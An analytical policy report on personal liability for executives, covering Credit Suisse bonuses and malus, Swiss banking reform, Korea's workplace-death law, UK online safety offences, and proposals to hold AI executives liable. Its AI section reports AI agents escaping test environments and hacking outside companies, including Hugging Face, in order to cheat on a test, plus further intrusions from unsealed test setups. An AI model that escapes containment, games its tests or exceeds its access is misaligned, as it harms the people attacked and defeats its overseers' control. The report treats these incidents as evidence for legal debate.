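The fall in the share price cost Credit Suisse's staff nearly 40 times as much as the government's cuts, yet the prospect of such a loss had not prevented years of scandals. One reason is that a fall in the share price spreads the cost of a bad decision over all shareholders. Suppose the head of a division holds CHF 5m of deferred shares in a bank worth CHF 25bn. A decision that loses the bank CHF 1bn takes about 4% off the share price and costs that person CHF 200,000. A slightly larger bonus could make up for that. Under malus, the bank could cancel the whole CHF 5m. But FINMA found that misconduct and excessive risk had only a minor effect on bonuses, malus and clawback at Credit Suisse. Senior people did particularly well from variable pay, even when involved in disciplinary cases.

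Credit Suisse also kept replacing what its staff lost. It based bonuses mainly on what competitors paid and left out losses it considered extraordinary. FINMA concluded that variable pay had become almost fixed. Because the bank set awards in francs, a lower share price meant that each new award contained more shares. The CHF 2.76bn still outstanding in 2023 was about a twelfth of the variable pay awarded over the decade, and staff had already received most of the rest.

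Credit Suisse's shareholders approved its pay report every year, although the last vote passed with only 50.6%. The pay rules set by FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, allowed exceptions if a bank explained why, and FINMA thought it would probably lose in court if it tried to go further.

Some of the losses may have had little to do with incentives. According to FINMA, Credit Suisse often fixed a weakness in one department but failed to spot the same weakness in another. Like the bank chiefs that Fahlenbrach and Stulz studied, its managers may simply have misjudged the risks.

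### Failures that did not happen

Credit Suisse's failure is good evidence that large holdings of deferred shares can't be relied on to keep a bank safe, but much weaker evidence about whether deferral makes failure less likely. Suppose five of a hundred large banks would fail in a decade without pay rules, and three would fail with them. With the rules in place, observers would see three failures, all at banks where the rules hadn't worked, and couldn't identify the two banks the rules had saved. They might also see three failures if the rules had no effect and the banks were lucky.

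Silicon Valley Bank's failure provides even less evidence about deferral, because no binding rule required the bank to defer pay. The bank's pay rewarded the bet that destroyed it, which fits the theory. But most American banks operated under the same weak pay rules and survived the rise in interest rates, so something else must also have set Silicon Valley Bank apart. Its customers were unusually similar, and most of their deposits were above the insured limit, which made a run more likely. Estimating how pay rules affect the chance of failure requires comparing many banks, as the studies of double liability do.

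The two cases tell us more about recovering pay after a failure than about deterring one. American regulators could not reclaim bonuses without a lawsuit, and the Swiss government could cancel unpaid bonuses but not recover paid ones. Legislators could fix both problems without knowing how much the changes would deter future executives.

### Switzerland's plan

Before the crisis, Switzerland's only statutory rule on bonuses was a power to restrict them during a rescue, and it had no senior managers regime. FINMA couldn't impose fines. Between 2012 and 2023 it completed 11 enforcement proceedings against Credit Suisse but only three against individuals. FINMA argued that a senior managers regime would make it easier to establish who was responsible.

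On 12 August 2026 the Swiss government published draft changes to banking law, summarised in the Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026). Banks with at least 250 employees would have to record which senior manager is responsible for which decisions, an approach modelled on the British regime, according to CMS's *Switzerland's too big to fail regulatory package* (2026). All banks would have to follow general principles on pay. Systemically important banks would also have to defer part of the variable pay of their most senior or highest-paid managers and be able to claw it back.

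Swissinfo's *Swiss Bankers Face Mandatory Bonus Deferral Under Reform* reports that FINMA could fine banks up to 10% of their annual operating revenue. Shareholders would ultimately pay those fines, as they did at TSB, so the effect on managers would depend mostly on the pay rules and on whether FINMA or the bank acts against individuals.

PA Consulting's *Individual Accountability Regimes*, a study for the Swiss government, recommended covering only the most senior people at the riskiest firms, and the limit of 250 employees partly follows that advice. The study warned that foreign regimes that began with banks had gradually spread to most of the financial industry.

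Credit Suisse's history gives some reason for caution about named responsibility. After the failure of Greensill, a finance company whose loans the bank had sold to clients, FINMA ordered the bank to draw up statements of responsibilities for about 600 senior managers. The order came only weeks before the bank's collapse, too late to show whether it would have helped. But the bank's London businesses had been under the British regime of named responsibility since 2016. That regime did not prevent the loss on Archegos, and in 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the London businesses £87m for poor risk management in the case.

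FINMA (2026) supports the drafts and wants lawmakers to adopt them as one package. The Swiss Bankers Association also favours a senior managers regime in principle (*Mammoth project enters next phase*, 2026). The consultation closed on 19 November 2026, and the government must still send a bill to parliament. Earlier in the year, parliament rejected a separate proposal to ban bankers' bonuses altogether.

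## Criminal liability for managers outside finance: South Korea and British online safety law

British prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone with causing a bank to fail, but South Korean courts have convicted dozens of executives since 2022 under a law that allows them to be imprisoned when workers die. Managers can also be imprisoned under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, mainly when their company misleads or disobeys the regulator rather than for harmful content on its platform as such.

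### What a Korean chief executive must do

The translation in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021) places the duty on the person who represents the business and has overall authority over it, or on someone with equivalent authority over safety. That person must:

- set up and run a safety management system, with the staff and money needed to prevent accidents
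- take steps to stop an accident from happening again
- carry out safety orders from the authorities
- manage the company so that it can meet its duties under other safety laws

These duties also protect contractors' workers if the company controls the workplace in practice. If a breach leads to a worker's death, the executive faces at least one year in prison, a fine of up to 1bn won (about $750,000), or both. An executive can still avoid prison, because a court can impose only the fine or suspend a prison term of up to three years. The company faces a separate fine of up to 5bn won. Similar rules cover members of the public killed by defective products, public facilities or transport.

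If a worker dies after falling from a scaffold that has no guard rail, the site supervisor has probably broken ordinary safety law. To convict the chief executive, prosecutors must also show that she neglected one of her own duties, such as arranging scaffold inspections, and that this neglect led to the missing rail and so to the death.

The Act took effect on 27 January 2022 for businesses with at least 50 staff and two years later for smaller ones. Businesses with fewer than five staff are exempt from the rules on workers. In construction, the starting date depended on the project's cost, so a small contractor could be liable from the beginning if the project cost 5bn won or more. This helps explain why building firms with fewer than 50 regular staff made up over half of the companies convicted in the first 31 months, according to Asia Business Daily's *Half of the Convictions Under the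 Serious Accident Punishment Act*.

### Many convictions, few prison terms

Court figures obtained by a member of parliament cover every first verdict up to June 2026. *중대재해로 사람 죽어도 10명 중 9명 ‘집행유예’* (장, 2026) gives the totals, which include companies as well as people.

| Result at first trial | Defendants |
|---|---|
| Suspended prison term | 98 |
| Prison term to be served | 9 |
| Fine | 75 |
| Acquittal | 16 |
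| Other or not specified | 30 |
| Total | 228 |

Many of the fines presumably fell on companies, which can't go to prison. The figures cover only verdicts, so they leave out cases still awaiting trial.

By June 2026, 85 executives had final convictions, of whom three went to prison and 77 received suspended terms. The companies' fines averaged 98m won, about 2% of the maximum. Final convictions are becoming more frequent. Of the 81 workplaces involved, 37 had convictions that became final in the first half of 2026, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea’s industrial accident disclosures flag contractor safety risks* (2026).

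The heaviest sentence followed a fire in June 2024 that killed 23 workers at Aricell, a lithium battery maker. The Supreme Court upheld a four-year term for the chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, in October 2026 (Jung, *Battery CEO's 4-year sentence upheld over fire that killed 23, mostly foreigners*, 2026). The trial court had given him 15 years. The appeal court cleared him of failing to provide an emergency exit on the second floor because safety rules did not specifically require one on every floor. It also took account of settlements with the victims' families (IANS, *Deadly plant fire*, 2026). Park's son, a senior manager at the company, received seven years.

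Repeated deaths don't always lead to prison. 김 (2026) reports in *10개월간 노동자 4명 숨진 세아베스틸 전 대표 ‘집유’…중대재해책임처벌 실효성 논란* that five workers died at SeAH Besteel's plant in Gunsan after the Act took effect, but a court suspended the former chief executive's two-year term in November 2026. In an earlier case, a court sent a chief executive to prison for a year, even though he had confessed and settled with the victim's family. The law firm Shin & Kim notes that courts had already punished him four times for safety violations, and that he was on trial when the fatal accident happened.

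The Supreme Court's sentencing commission is considering a guideline with a basic range of 18 months to four years for a fatal accident, and up to 15 years in aggravated cases. Courts could still suspend most sentences in the basic range.

Convictions have also become less certain. The first 22 verdicts were all guilty, according to Asia Business Daily's *86% of CEOs Violating the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Receive Suspended Sentences*. More recently, courts have wanted proof of how an executive's own instructions or use of authority contributed to the accident, and one court acquitted a company chairman (Asia Business Daily).

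When a chief executive is acquitted, lower-ranking managers may still be convicted. At an air cargo firm in Incheon, a mechanic died when a wheel trapped him against the vehicle he was repairing. The court acquitted the chief executive but convicted the safety manager and a team leader under older laws and gave them suspended sentences, according to 서울신문's *견인차 점검하다 바퀴에 끼여 30대 사망…업체 대표 ‘중처법’ 무죄* (2026). Parliament had passed the Act to make the people above them liable. The head of a small firm, who often gives instructions on site, is easier to connect to an accident than the chairman of a large group. British critics likewise expected the heads of small banks to be easier to prosecute.

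### Have workplace deaths fallen?

The labour ministry's count of deaths in accidents it investigates reached a record low in 2026. The figures below cover January to September and come from Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026).

| Year | Deaths |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 510 |
| 2023 | 459 |
| 2024 | 443 |
| 2025 | 457 |
| 2026 | 366 |

This series began in the same year as the Act, so it has no earlier figures for comparison. An older count, based on insurance records, shows that the death rate was already falling, from 15.56 per 100,000 workers in 2000 to 4.31 in 2021 (Kang 2022, *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea*). Some further decline was therefore likely even without the Act.

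Almost two-thirds of the fall since 2022 came in 2026, four years after the Act took effect. By then the government had declared a "war" on workplace accidents and increased inspections, according to NewsTomato's *3분기 산재 사망 첫 300명대…'역대 최저'* (2026). Deaths fell by 21.4% at workplaces with 50 or more staff and by 18.9% at smaller ones. These similar falls are consistent with a nationwide cause such as the inspections, but they could also be a delayed effect of the Act, which covered most small firms by 2026. The total also depends heavily on single disasters. Deaths in manufacturing rose by 10.9%, partly because a factory fire in March killed 14 people.

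No published study seems to compare deaths at firms under the Act with deaths at similar firms outside it. The Act's phased start would make such a study possible. For two years it covered manufacturers with 60 staff but not those with 40, so a difference-in-differences study could test whether deaths fell faster at the larger firms. However, the smaller firms knew the Act would later cover them and may have improved safety early, which would make the Act look less effective than it was.

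Park and Hahn (2024), in *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?*, use a game-theoretic model to show that heavier liability for executives does not guarantee fewer accidents. They argue that any analysis must consider how much control executives have over workers. An executive with little control over what happens on site may be better protected by preparing a legal defence than by trying to prevent the accident.

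### Bulletproof documents

Companies began preparing such defences almost at once. Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* quotes a complaint that everyone on site was busy producing paperwork to protect the chief executive. Critics thought firms were collecting proof of compliance when they should have been removing hazards.

The Act encourages this because it punishes executives for lacking a management system, which consists partly of documents. It also leaves much of the system's design to the company. According to 민주노동연구원 (2025), the research institute of a Korean trade union confederation, lawmakers drew on Britain's corporate manslaughter law and so adopted the British approach of letting firms regulate their own safety. Firms can therefore fit their checks to their real hazards, but a cynical firm can just buy a set of forms.

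이데일리's *CEO 처벌 커지자 달라진 기업…안전 예산, R&D보다 빨리 늘었다* (2026) reports that many companies long spent more on legal responses and compensation than on preventing accidents, but that rising legal risks have since led firms to invest more in safety, with safety budgets growing faster than research budgets. This is encouraging, but a budget can grow quickly from a low base, and some of the money may pay for consultants to prepare paperwork. Fewer deaths would be better evidence. The same article reports that more than 800 people still die each year, compared with an insurance-based count of 828 in 2021, the last year before the Act.

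The Act may also have reduced companies' long-term environmental and social investment. A study in the *Journal of Asian Economics*, reported by Asia Business Daily, suggests that higher compliance costs and uncertainty can discourage such investment.

### When a British online manager commits a crime

The Online Safety Act requires online platforms and search services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company that fails to do so up to £18m or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The company's failure alone does not make its managers criminally liable. They commit an offence mainly in two situations.

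Under Britain's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can send a company an information notice and require it to name a senior manager who is in a position to make sure it complies. If the company ignores the notice, knowingly gives false answers or destroys evidence, the named manager is also guilty of an offence unless he or she took all reasonable steps to prevent this. The more serious information offences carry up to two years in prison.

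The other offence concerns disobeying Ofcom. When Ofcom believes that a company has broken its duties, it sends a provisional notice and considers the company's reply. It can then issue a confirmation decision, which sets out the breach and what the company must do about it. Under the 2023 Act, defying such a decision without reasonable excuse was a crime only if the decision concerned the protection of children or child sexual abuse material. Managers are also guilty if they consented to or connived at the company's offence, or if their neglect caused it.

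The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, extended this crime to intimate images shared without consent. Platforms must now take down such an image within 48 hours of a report. New Law Journal's *Making tech execs criminally liable* (2026) described the government's proposal as a threat to executives whose platforms miss that deadline. The final offence is narrower and applies to someone who has received a confirmation decision containing an "intimate image content requirement" and fails to comply without reasonable excuse, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. UKTN's *Tech executives to be criminally liable for non compliance with Ofcom* (2026) reports that offenders could face a fine, prison or both.

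Suppose a platform leaves a reported image up for five days. Ofcom can fine the company, but no manager has committed this offence. If Ofcom then orders the company to fix its reporting system by June and the chief executive decides to ignore the order, she could go to prison.

Lawmakers backed the intimate-image measure and dropped a proposed crime for developers of harmful AI chatbots in the same April debate, according to *UK plan to criminalize platform bosses over abusive images backed by lawmakers* (Figueiredo, 2026). Another section of the 2026 Act, section 250, works in the opposite direction by making a company criminally liable when a senior manager commits an offence while acting within their authority (Kingsley Napley, 2026).

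No prosecution of a senior manager under the Online Safety Act seems to have been reported. The main safety duties began only in 2025, so there has been little time for a company to break one, receive a confirmation decision and defy it. Ofcom has penalised companies over information, including a file-sharing service it fined £20,000 in December 2025 for failing to comply with a notice (Kingsley Napley). Prosecutors may also struggle to reach the right people. The lawyer Henrietta Ronson told New Law Journal that many of the relevant decision-makers are outside Britain.

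### Punishing harm or punishing concealment

| | Korean Act | British information offences | Defying a British confirmation decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a case | A death, or serious injury or illness | A missing or false answer, or destroyed evidence | The company does not do what Ofcom ordered |
| What prosecutors must prove about the manager | Neglect of a safety duty, which led to the accident | Failure to take all reasonable steps to prevent the company's offence | Consent, connivance or neglect |
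| Must someone have suffered harm? | Yes | No | No |
| Likely dispute | Whether a decision at head office led to the accident | What the manager knew about the answer and did to check it | Whether the company had a reasonable excuse |

The British offences should be easier to prove, because prosecutors can compare a company's statements to the regulator with its own records, or its actions with the requirements of the order. They don't have to trace a death back through several layers of management. The Wells Fargo case fits this pattern, since Carrie Tolstedt was convicted only of obstructing a bank examination, not over the sales targets.

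The chance of punishment also differs between the two countries. Suppose a Korean executive's neglect adds two percentage points to the yearly chance of a fatal accident. If courts convict the executive after half of such accidents and send 8% of those convicted to prison, roughly the share so far, the neglect adds about a 1 in 1,200 chance of prison each year. A British executive who ignores a confirmation decision already has the regulator's attention and can't claim ignorance of what the decision required.

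The two designs give managers different reasons to hide or reveal problems. Suppose a safety survey would find 40 hazards at a factory that can afford to fix only 30 this year. Under the Korean Act, the survey would help show that the chief executive ran a proper system. But if one of the ten unfixed hazards killed someone, the survey would also prove that she knew about the hazard. She therefore has some reason to prefer a vague survey and to keep minor injuries and near misses out of the records, although a death is hard to conceal.

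If British information offences applied to the factory, a manager's safest course would be to hand over the survey when the regulator asked for it, because the manager would commit a crime by hiding hazards but not by leaving them unfixed. A manager could still avoid liability by never ordering a survey. Ofcom can limit such wilful ignorance by requiring a company to generate information it does not already have, but Ofcom's staff must first know what to ask for.

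Disclosure offences also depend on an alert regulator in other ways. A manager who answers every question honestly and obeys every order commits no offence, even if the platform does serious harm that Ofcom never noticed. The Korean Act can punish neglect that no inspector had spotted. It also requires executives to carry out official safety orders, much as British law requires compliance with a confirmation decision. But ignoring such an order is a crime under the Act only if doing so leads to a death or to serious injury or illness.

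## Proposals to make AI executives personally liable

The main frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union penalize companies, not the people who run them. After AI agents hacked outside companies in the summer of 2026, members of Congress announced bills that could send AI developers to prison. None appears to have become law by December 2026, and it is not always clear whether they would apply to a chief executive.

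### Who pays under current law

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It lets companies design their own safeguards but has government bodies verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) calls this approach a critical first step. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for companies that provide general-purpose models.

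| Law | Who pays | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer | $1m per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones |
| EU AI Act | The provider of the model | €15m or 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher |

SB 53's penalties apply only to developers with over $500m in yearly revenue, so a single fine, capped at $1m, is less than 0.2% of revenue. The European fine could exceed $10bn for a company as large as Google's parent, Alphabet, but shareholders would bear it.

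Some older laws already hold executives personally liable. An executive who deliberately misleads investors commits fraud, whether or not the company is listed. At listed companies, the chief executive and chief financial officer must also certify the accounts. Under a section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act separate from its clawback rule, wilfully certifying false accounts carries up to 20 years in prison. These laws protect investors, so they apply to a dangerous AI model only if executives misled investors about it.

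Company law in Delaware, where several leading AI companies are incorporated, requires directors and officers to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks. An executive who ignored repeated warnings about a model could breach this duty. But shareholders would normally have to sue on the company's behalf and prove bad faith, and any damages would go to the company instead of the people harmed. Insurers might pay those damages, as they did in the Wells Fargo settlement. Victims can sue an executive who personally took part in a negligent act, but participation is hard to prove against someone several levels above the engineers.

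### The White House accord and the Federal Trade Commission

On 29 September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. It commits them to internal risk controls, independent audits and board-level oversight of safety, according to *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (Tsetis, 2026). President Trump called it "morally binding" (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so executives do not break the law merely because their company ignores it.

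A broken promise could still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices, and it has often counted a company's failure to keep its public promises as deception. The agency was already investigating AI companies when the executives signed. In October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). An executive who lies under oath commits a crime, although the demand itself is not an accusation.

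The Federal Trade Commission can also impose duties on individuals. After a data breach at Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, the commission's 2023 order named both the company and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas. Rellas paid no fine, but he must set up a security programme at certain other companies he goes on to run, a duty that a penalty on Drizly alone would not have imposed.

### The Hawley and Murphy bill on hacking

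In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards escaped the test environment and reached the internet. They hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and at least one other company to try to cheat on the test. About 700 agents took part, according to *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026). Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and disclosed three previously unnoticed intrusions from environments it had left unsealed "due to a misunderstanding".

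Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that reports of the OpenAI incident would read like a criminal indictment if the words "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent". But the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, fits such cases poorly. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and no one at OpenAI had told the agents to hack anybody. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not rely on the current law to bring a charge. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, thinks the companies' defence weakens with each incident because they now know what their agents can do.

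Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October to close this gap. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, sets out its main terms:

- A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
- An operator would be liable for using an agent while knowing that it would recklessly cause damage.
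- State attorneys general, as well as the federal one, could bring cases.

Murphy wants the bill to reach executives, who he said could go to jail if their products cause damage. In his press release, carried by Targeted News Service, he promised to make developers put safety first or "Face Prison Time". But the provisions 葉 lists apply to developers and operators and do not mention executives. The existing hacking law applies to "whoever" commits the offence, which includes individuals. To convict a chief executive as a developer, prosecutors would probably still have to show that "developer" covers the person in charge as well as the company.

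The required mental state is also uncertain. Hawley described the test for AI companies as reckless design, and recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a known risk. "Should have known" is a lower standard, because it covers people who were unaware of a danger that a reasonable developer would have noticed. In Anthropic's misunderstanding, someone who sincerely believed that the test environment was sealed was probably not reckless, but might have been negligent for not checking.

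Even under the lower standard, prosecutors might still not charge the company's top executives. An engineer who set up the test would have left records of the work, but a chief executive could say that nobody had passed on the warnings. British regulators faced a similar problem at HBOS, where they punished only the head of one division.

Reports disagree about whether the senators had introduced the bill by early October. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, described only plans to introduce it. No committee appears to have voted on the bill by December.

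### Twenty years for building superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much more drastic bill in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit the development of AI far more capable than humans, pause other advanced AI development and set up a cabinet-level agency to protect the public from AI. Violators could get up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as for illegally designing a nuclear weapon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs*.

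The article says that "entities/developers" would face these penalties, but a company can't go to prison, so individuals would have to answer for a violation, perhaps the executives who approved a training run or the engineers who carried it out. It is also unclear whether prosecutors would have to prove that these people knew the project was illegal.

Unlike the Hawley and Murphy bill, this one would apply even if no one had been harmed. Prosecutors would only have to show that a company did prohibited work, which should make a case easier to prove, as with defiance of an Ofcom order. But superintelligence is hard to define before anyone has built it. An executive could honestly expect a new model to fall short of the prohibited level and then find that it didn't. A limit on computing power would be clearer, but it would stop some harmless projects and miss dangerous ones that needed less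 computing.

Tom's Hardware expects strong opposition in Congress, and the bill does not appear to have advanced since September.

### Bills that stop at the company

No bill before Congress appears to require executives to certify safety statements the way they certify accounts. Tsetis points out that executives can be personally liable for misstating revenue to investors, but not for decisions that endanger the public. A certification rule would address this gap, but only by punishing false statements, as the British information offences do. An executive who truthfully reported a serious danger and released the model anyway would not be liable under it.

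The main federal safety proposals focus on companies. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require safety reports, incident reporting and independent audits. Senators have also discussed requiring companies to show that they take reasonable precautions, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026).

Three members of the House released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. The bill would allow civil penalties and give the government emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. The announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), does not mention liability for executives, but the sponsors have not yet published the full text.

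Another of Hawley's bills, the GUARD Act, has the unanimous support of the Senate Judiciary Committee. It would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with children or encourage them to harm themselves, according to Sun Times News' *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to protect kids from AI Chatbots passes committee*. This suggests that criminal penalties for AI companies can win support from both parties when the harm is specific and the victims are children.

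### Liability without fault

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has written a model bill for state legislatures, Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. It would impose strict liability, which means that a frontier developer would have to pay for catastrophic harm however careful it had been. The developer could not escape by arguing that the model had acted autonomously. Any one of these outcomes would count as catastrophic:

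- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1bn of property damage within 12 months

The bill applies mainly to companies but might also cover executives. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who controls one through "day-to-day managerial authority" over the development, training, evaluation or release of models. It exempts passive investors and board members without such authority. A chief executive who decides when to release a model could therefore be liable. But a court might decide that this wording covers only parent companies and other affiliates, because lawmakers often use similar phrases for corporate groups.

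If the definition covers chief executives, victims could demand the full amount from either the chief executive or the company. After an accident that caused $5bn of damage, they would normally pursue the company, which would have more money. They would pursue the executive's personal assets mainly if the company could not pay. This resembles double liability at the old American banks, except that the executive's liability would have no upper limit.

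The bill's ban on indemnification might still let the company pay its chief executive's damages. The ban cancels only promises by someone other than a frontier developer to cover a developer's liability, and the company is a frontier developer. The ban is meant to stop AI companies from passing the cost to their business customers. Read literally, it might also cancel ordinary liability insurance, because an insurer is not a frontier developer. That would make it harder for victims to collect if damages exceeded the company's assets.

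Slabe, a research fellow who previously worked on Australian workplace manslaughter law, proposes a new crime for which prosecutors would have to prove that a company had developed and deployed an AI system that caused serious harm. Deployment would include internal use, so the law would cover accidents during testing. The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. A court could order a convicted company to withdraw the model or run a supervised compliance programme.

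This proposal follows the British offence of failing to prevent fraud, created in 2023. Slabe would put the burden of proof on the company because it holds the evidence. Parliament rejected a similar reversal of the burden for senior bankers, but there is less reason to object when the defendant is a company, which can't go to prison. Slabe expects a conviction to affect executives through their careers and reputations. Earlier cases give some reason to doubt this. Credit Suisse, for example, kept paying senior people large bonuses through years of scandals.

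### The case for personal liability

The economist Dean Baker and Tsetis, who co-founded the supplement company Nutrafol and has invested in Anthropic and xAI, both favour personal liability for AI executives. Tsetis argues that penalties on companies are not enough, because companies treat fines as an ordinary expense and executives can make billions from risky decisions without risking anything themselves. Saying that executives risk nothing is an exaggeration, since a founder's shares could become worthless after a disaster. But an executive who had already sold many shares could still make money overall, as those at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers did.

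Tsetis also draws on his experience of selling a product that people swallow. He argues that a checklist makes a company test for known hazards, while personal liability makes its leader worry about hazards that aren't on the list. It also gives the leader a reason to make sure employees report problems early. This is one executive's account of his own conduct, but some British bankers have also reported paying closer attention under the Senior Managers Regime.

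Food and drug law already has an unusually strict rule for executives. The Supreme Court has twice upheld convictions of senior officers for violations by their employees, in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975). Prosecutors did not have to prove that the officers took part in the violations or even knew about them. An officer could escape conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation. Park, who ran a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, paid a $250 fine because rodents had contaminated food in a warehouse. Slabe notes that the Court has largely confined criminal liability without fault to regulatory offences with modest penalties, so the cases are a poor basis for long prison terms.

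Tsetis would hold executives liable if they knowingly released a seriously dangerous system, ignored or underfunded their safety teams, or hid problems from regulators and the public. He does not want to punish executives for every failure, and he leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

It would probably be easiest to prove that an executive hid problems, as the case against Carrie Tolstedt at Wells Fargo showed. Underfunding safety is a much vaguer charge, because nobody has established how much a company should spend on it.

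Prosecutors might find it easier to prove that executives knew of a danger at AI companies than at banks. The people who ran HBOS believed it was a conservative bank, while some leaders of AI companies have publicly warned that their technology could escape human control. But a general warning can't be enough for a conviction, or those leaders could be guilty whenever they released a model that caused harm. Prosecutors would need more specific evidence, such as a report showing that the model had tried to break out of its test environment.

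### The objections

Critics worry that executives could not know in advance what the law required. The Hawley and Murphy bill refers to reasonable safeguards, but companies and researchers still disagree about how to contain AI agents. Forkast News raises the same concern about a legal theory in Florida that bases criminal liability on practical control over an AI system. Under that theory, following a checklist of technical standards would not protect a company. Ohm sees flexibility as a strength of ordinary civil law because courts can apply old principles to new technology. This argument is good for damages but weaker for prison terms, because people should be able to tell beforehand what is a crime. Regulators could reduce the problem by publishing minimum standards and updating them often.

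Liability might also discourage companies from looking for problems or reporting them. When Anthropic disclosed the three intrusions, it gave prosecutors evidence that its agents could hack. A "should have known" test helps a little, because a company can't defend itself just by saying it didn't look. But companies would still have a reason to hide the problems they find.

Suppose an executive learns of an intrusion that nobody outside the company has noticed. Reporting it would lead to a $3m penalty. Hiding it carries a 30% chance of discovery and the same penalty, so it would cost the executive $0.9m on average. To make reporting cheaper than hiding, the law could add a penalty of more than $7m for concealment, because a 30% chance of losing $10m costs $3m on average, or it could cut the penalty for prompt reporting to less than $0.9m.

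Selective prosecution is another risk. The Hawley and Murphy bill would let any state attorney general bring a case. Most of them are elected and could gain from prosecuting a famous executive, even if a less prominent one had behaved worse. Slabe reports that 15 states have already demanded records from OpenAI and that Alabama has sent it a subpoena. Federal enforcement could instead be too lenient, because the president appoints the attorney general and Trump has already welcomed some of the possible defendants to the White House. An independent regulator might be less exposed to such pressures, but British experience suggests that it might also bring very few cases.

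The most common objection is that liability would slow innovation. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that two of Hawley's earlier bills would set back AI and the American economy. One of them, the AI LEAD Act, would let people sue when AI products harm them. At the September hearing, Republican senators such as Joni Ernst and Rick Scott emphasised the need to compete with China. In a statement to Roll Call, OpenAI said it supports legislation that "materially raises the safety bar" but did not say whether executives should be personally liable.

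These critics' argument is stronger when penalties are personal, although they were not discussing prison terms for executives. Suppose releasing a new medical model would bring patients $10bn of benefits and carry a 1% chance of causing $100bn of harm. The expected harm is $1bn, so the release is worthwhile on average. But the chief executive would receive only a small part of the benefit and might refuse even a 1% chance of prison.

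Slabe similarly argues that a law that convicted careful companies would deter valuable work, because AI has many more beneficial uses than most activities subject to strict liability, such as transporting nuclear waste. His defence of having taken reasonable precautions largely answers this objection, provided companies know which precautions count as reasonable.

Personal liability could also deter people from leading AI companies, although most British banks and insurers reported no trouble filling senior posts under the Senior Managers Regime. Managers under that regime mostly face fines and bans, so it is a poor guide to how AI executives would respond to a possible 20 years in prison.

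## How deferral, clawback and named responsibility would work at a frontier AI company

Bank pay rules are designed for executives who get a large bonus every year from a board that can withhold it. The founders of leading AI companies get most of their wealth from shares they already own, and some control the votes that choose the board. If AI companies copied the bank rules unchanged, the rules would mostly affect the managers below the founders.

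### AI leaders' pay and power

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that each of its seven founders then held about $20bn of shares, after selling about $280m more in the offering. A month earlier, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) had valued each stake at $14bn, based on the last private share price. The listing therefore made each founder about $6bn richer on paper.

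The founders' yearly pay is small compared with their shareholdings. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, each earn a $1.4m salary. In 2026 each also received about 1.4m share options and 2.9m share units, which turn into shares in quarterly instalments over several years if the two executives stay. At $85 a share, the price the day after the listing, each executive's units were worth about $250m, little more than 1% of a founder's holding.

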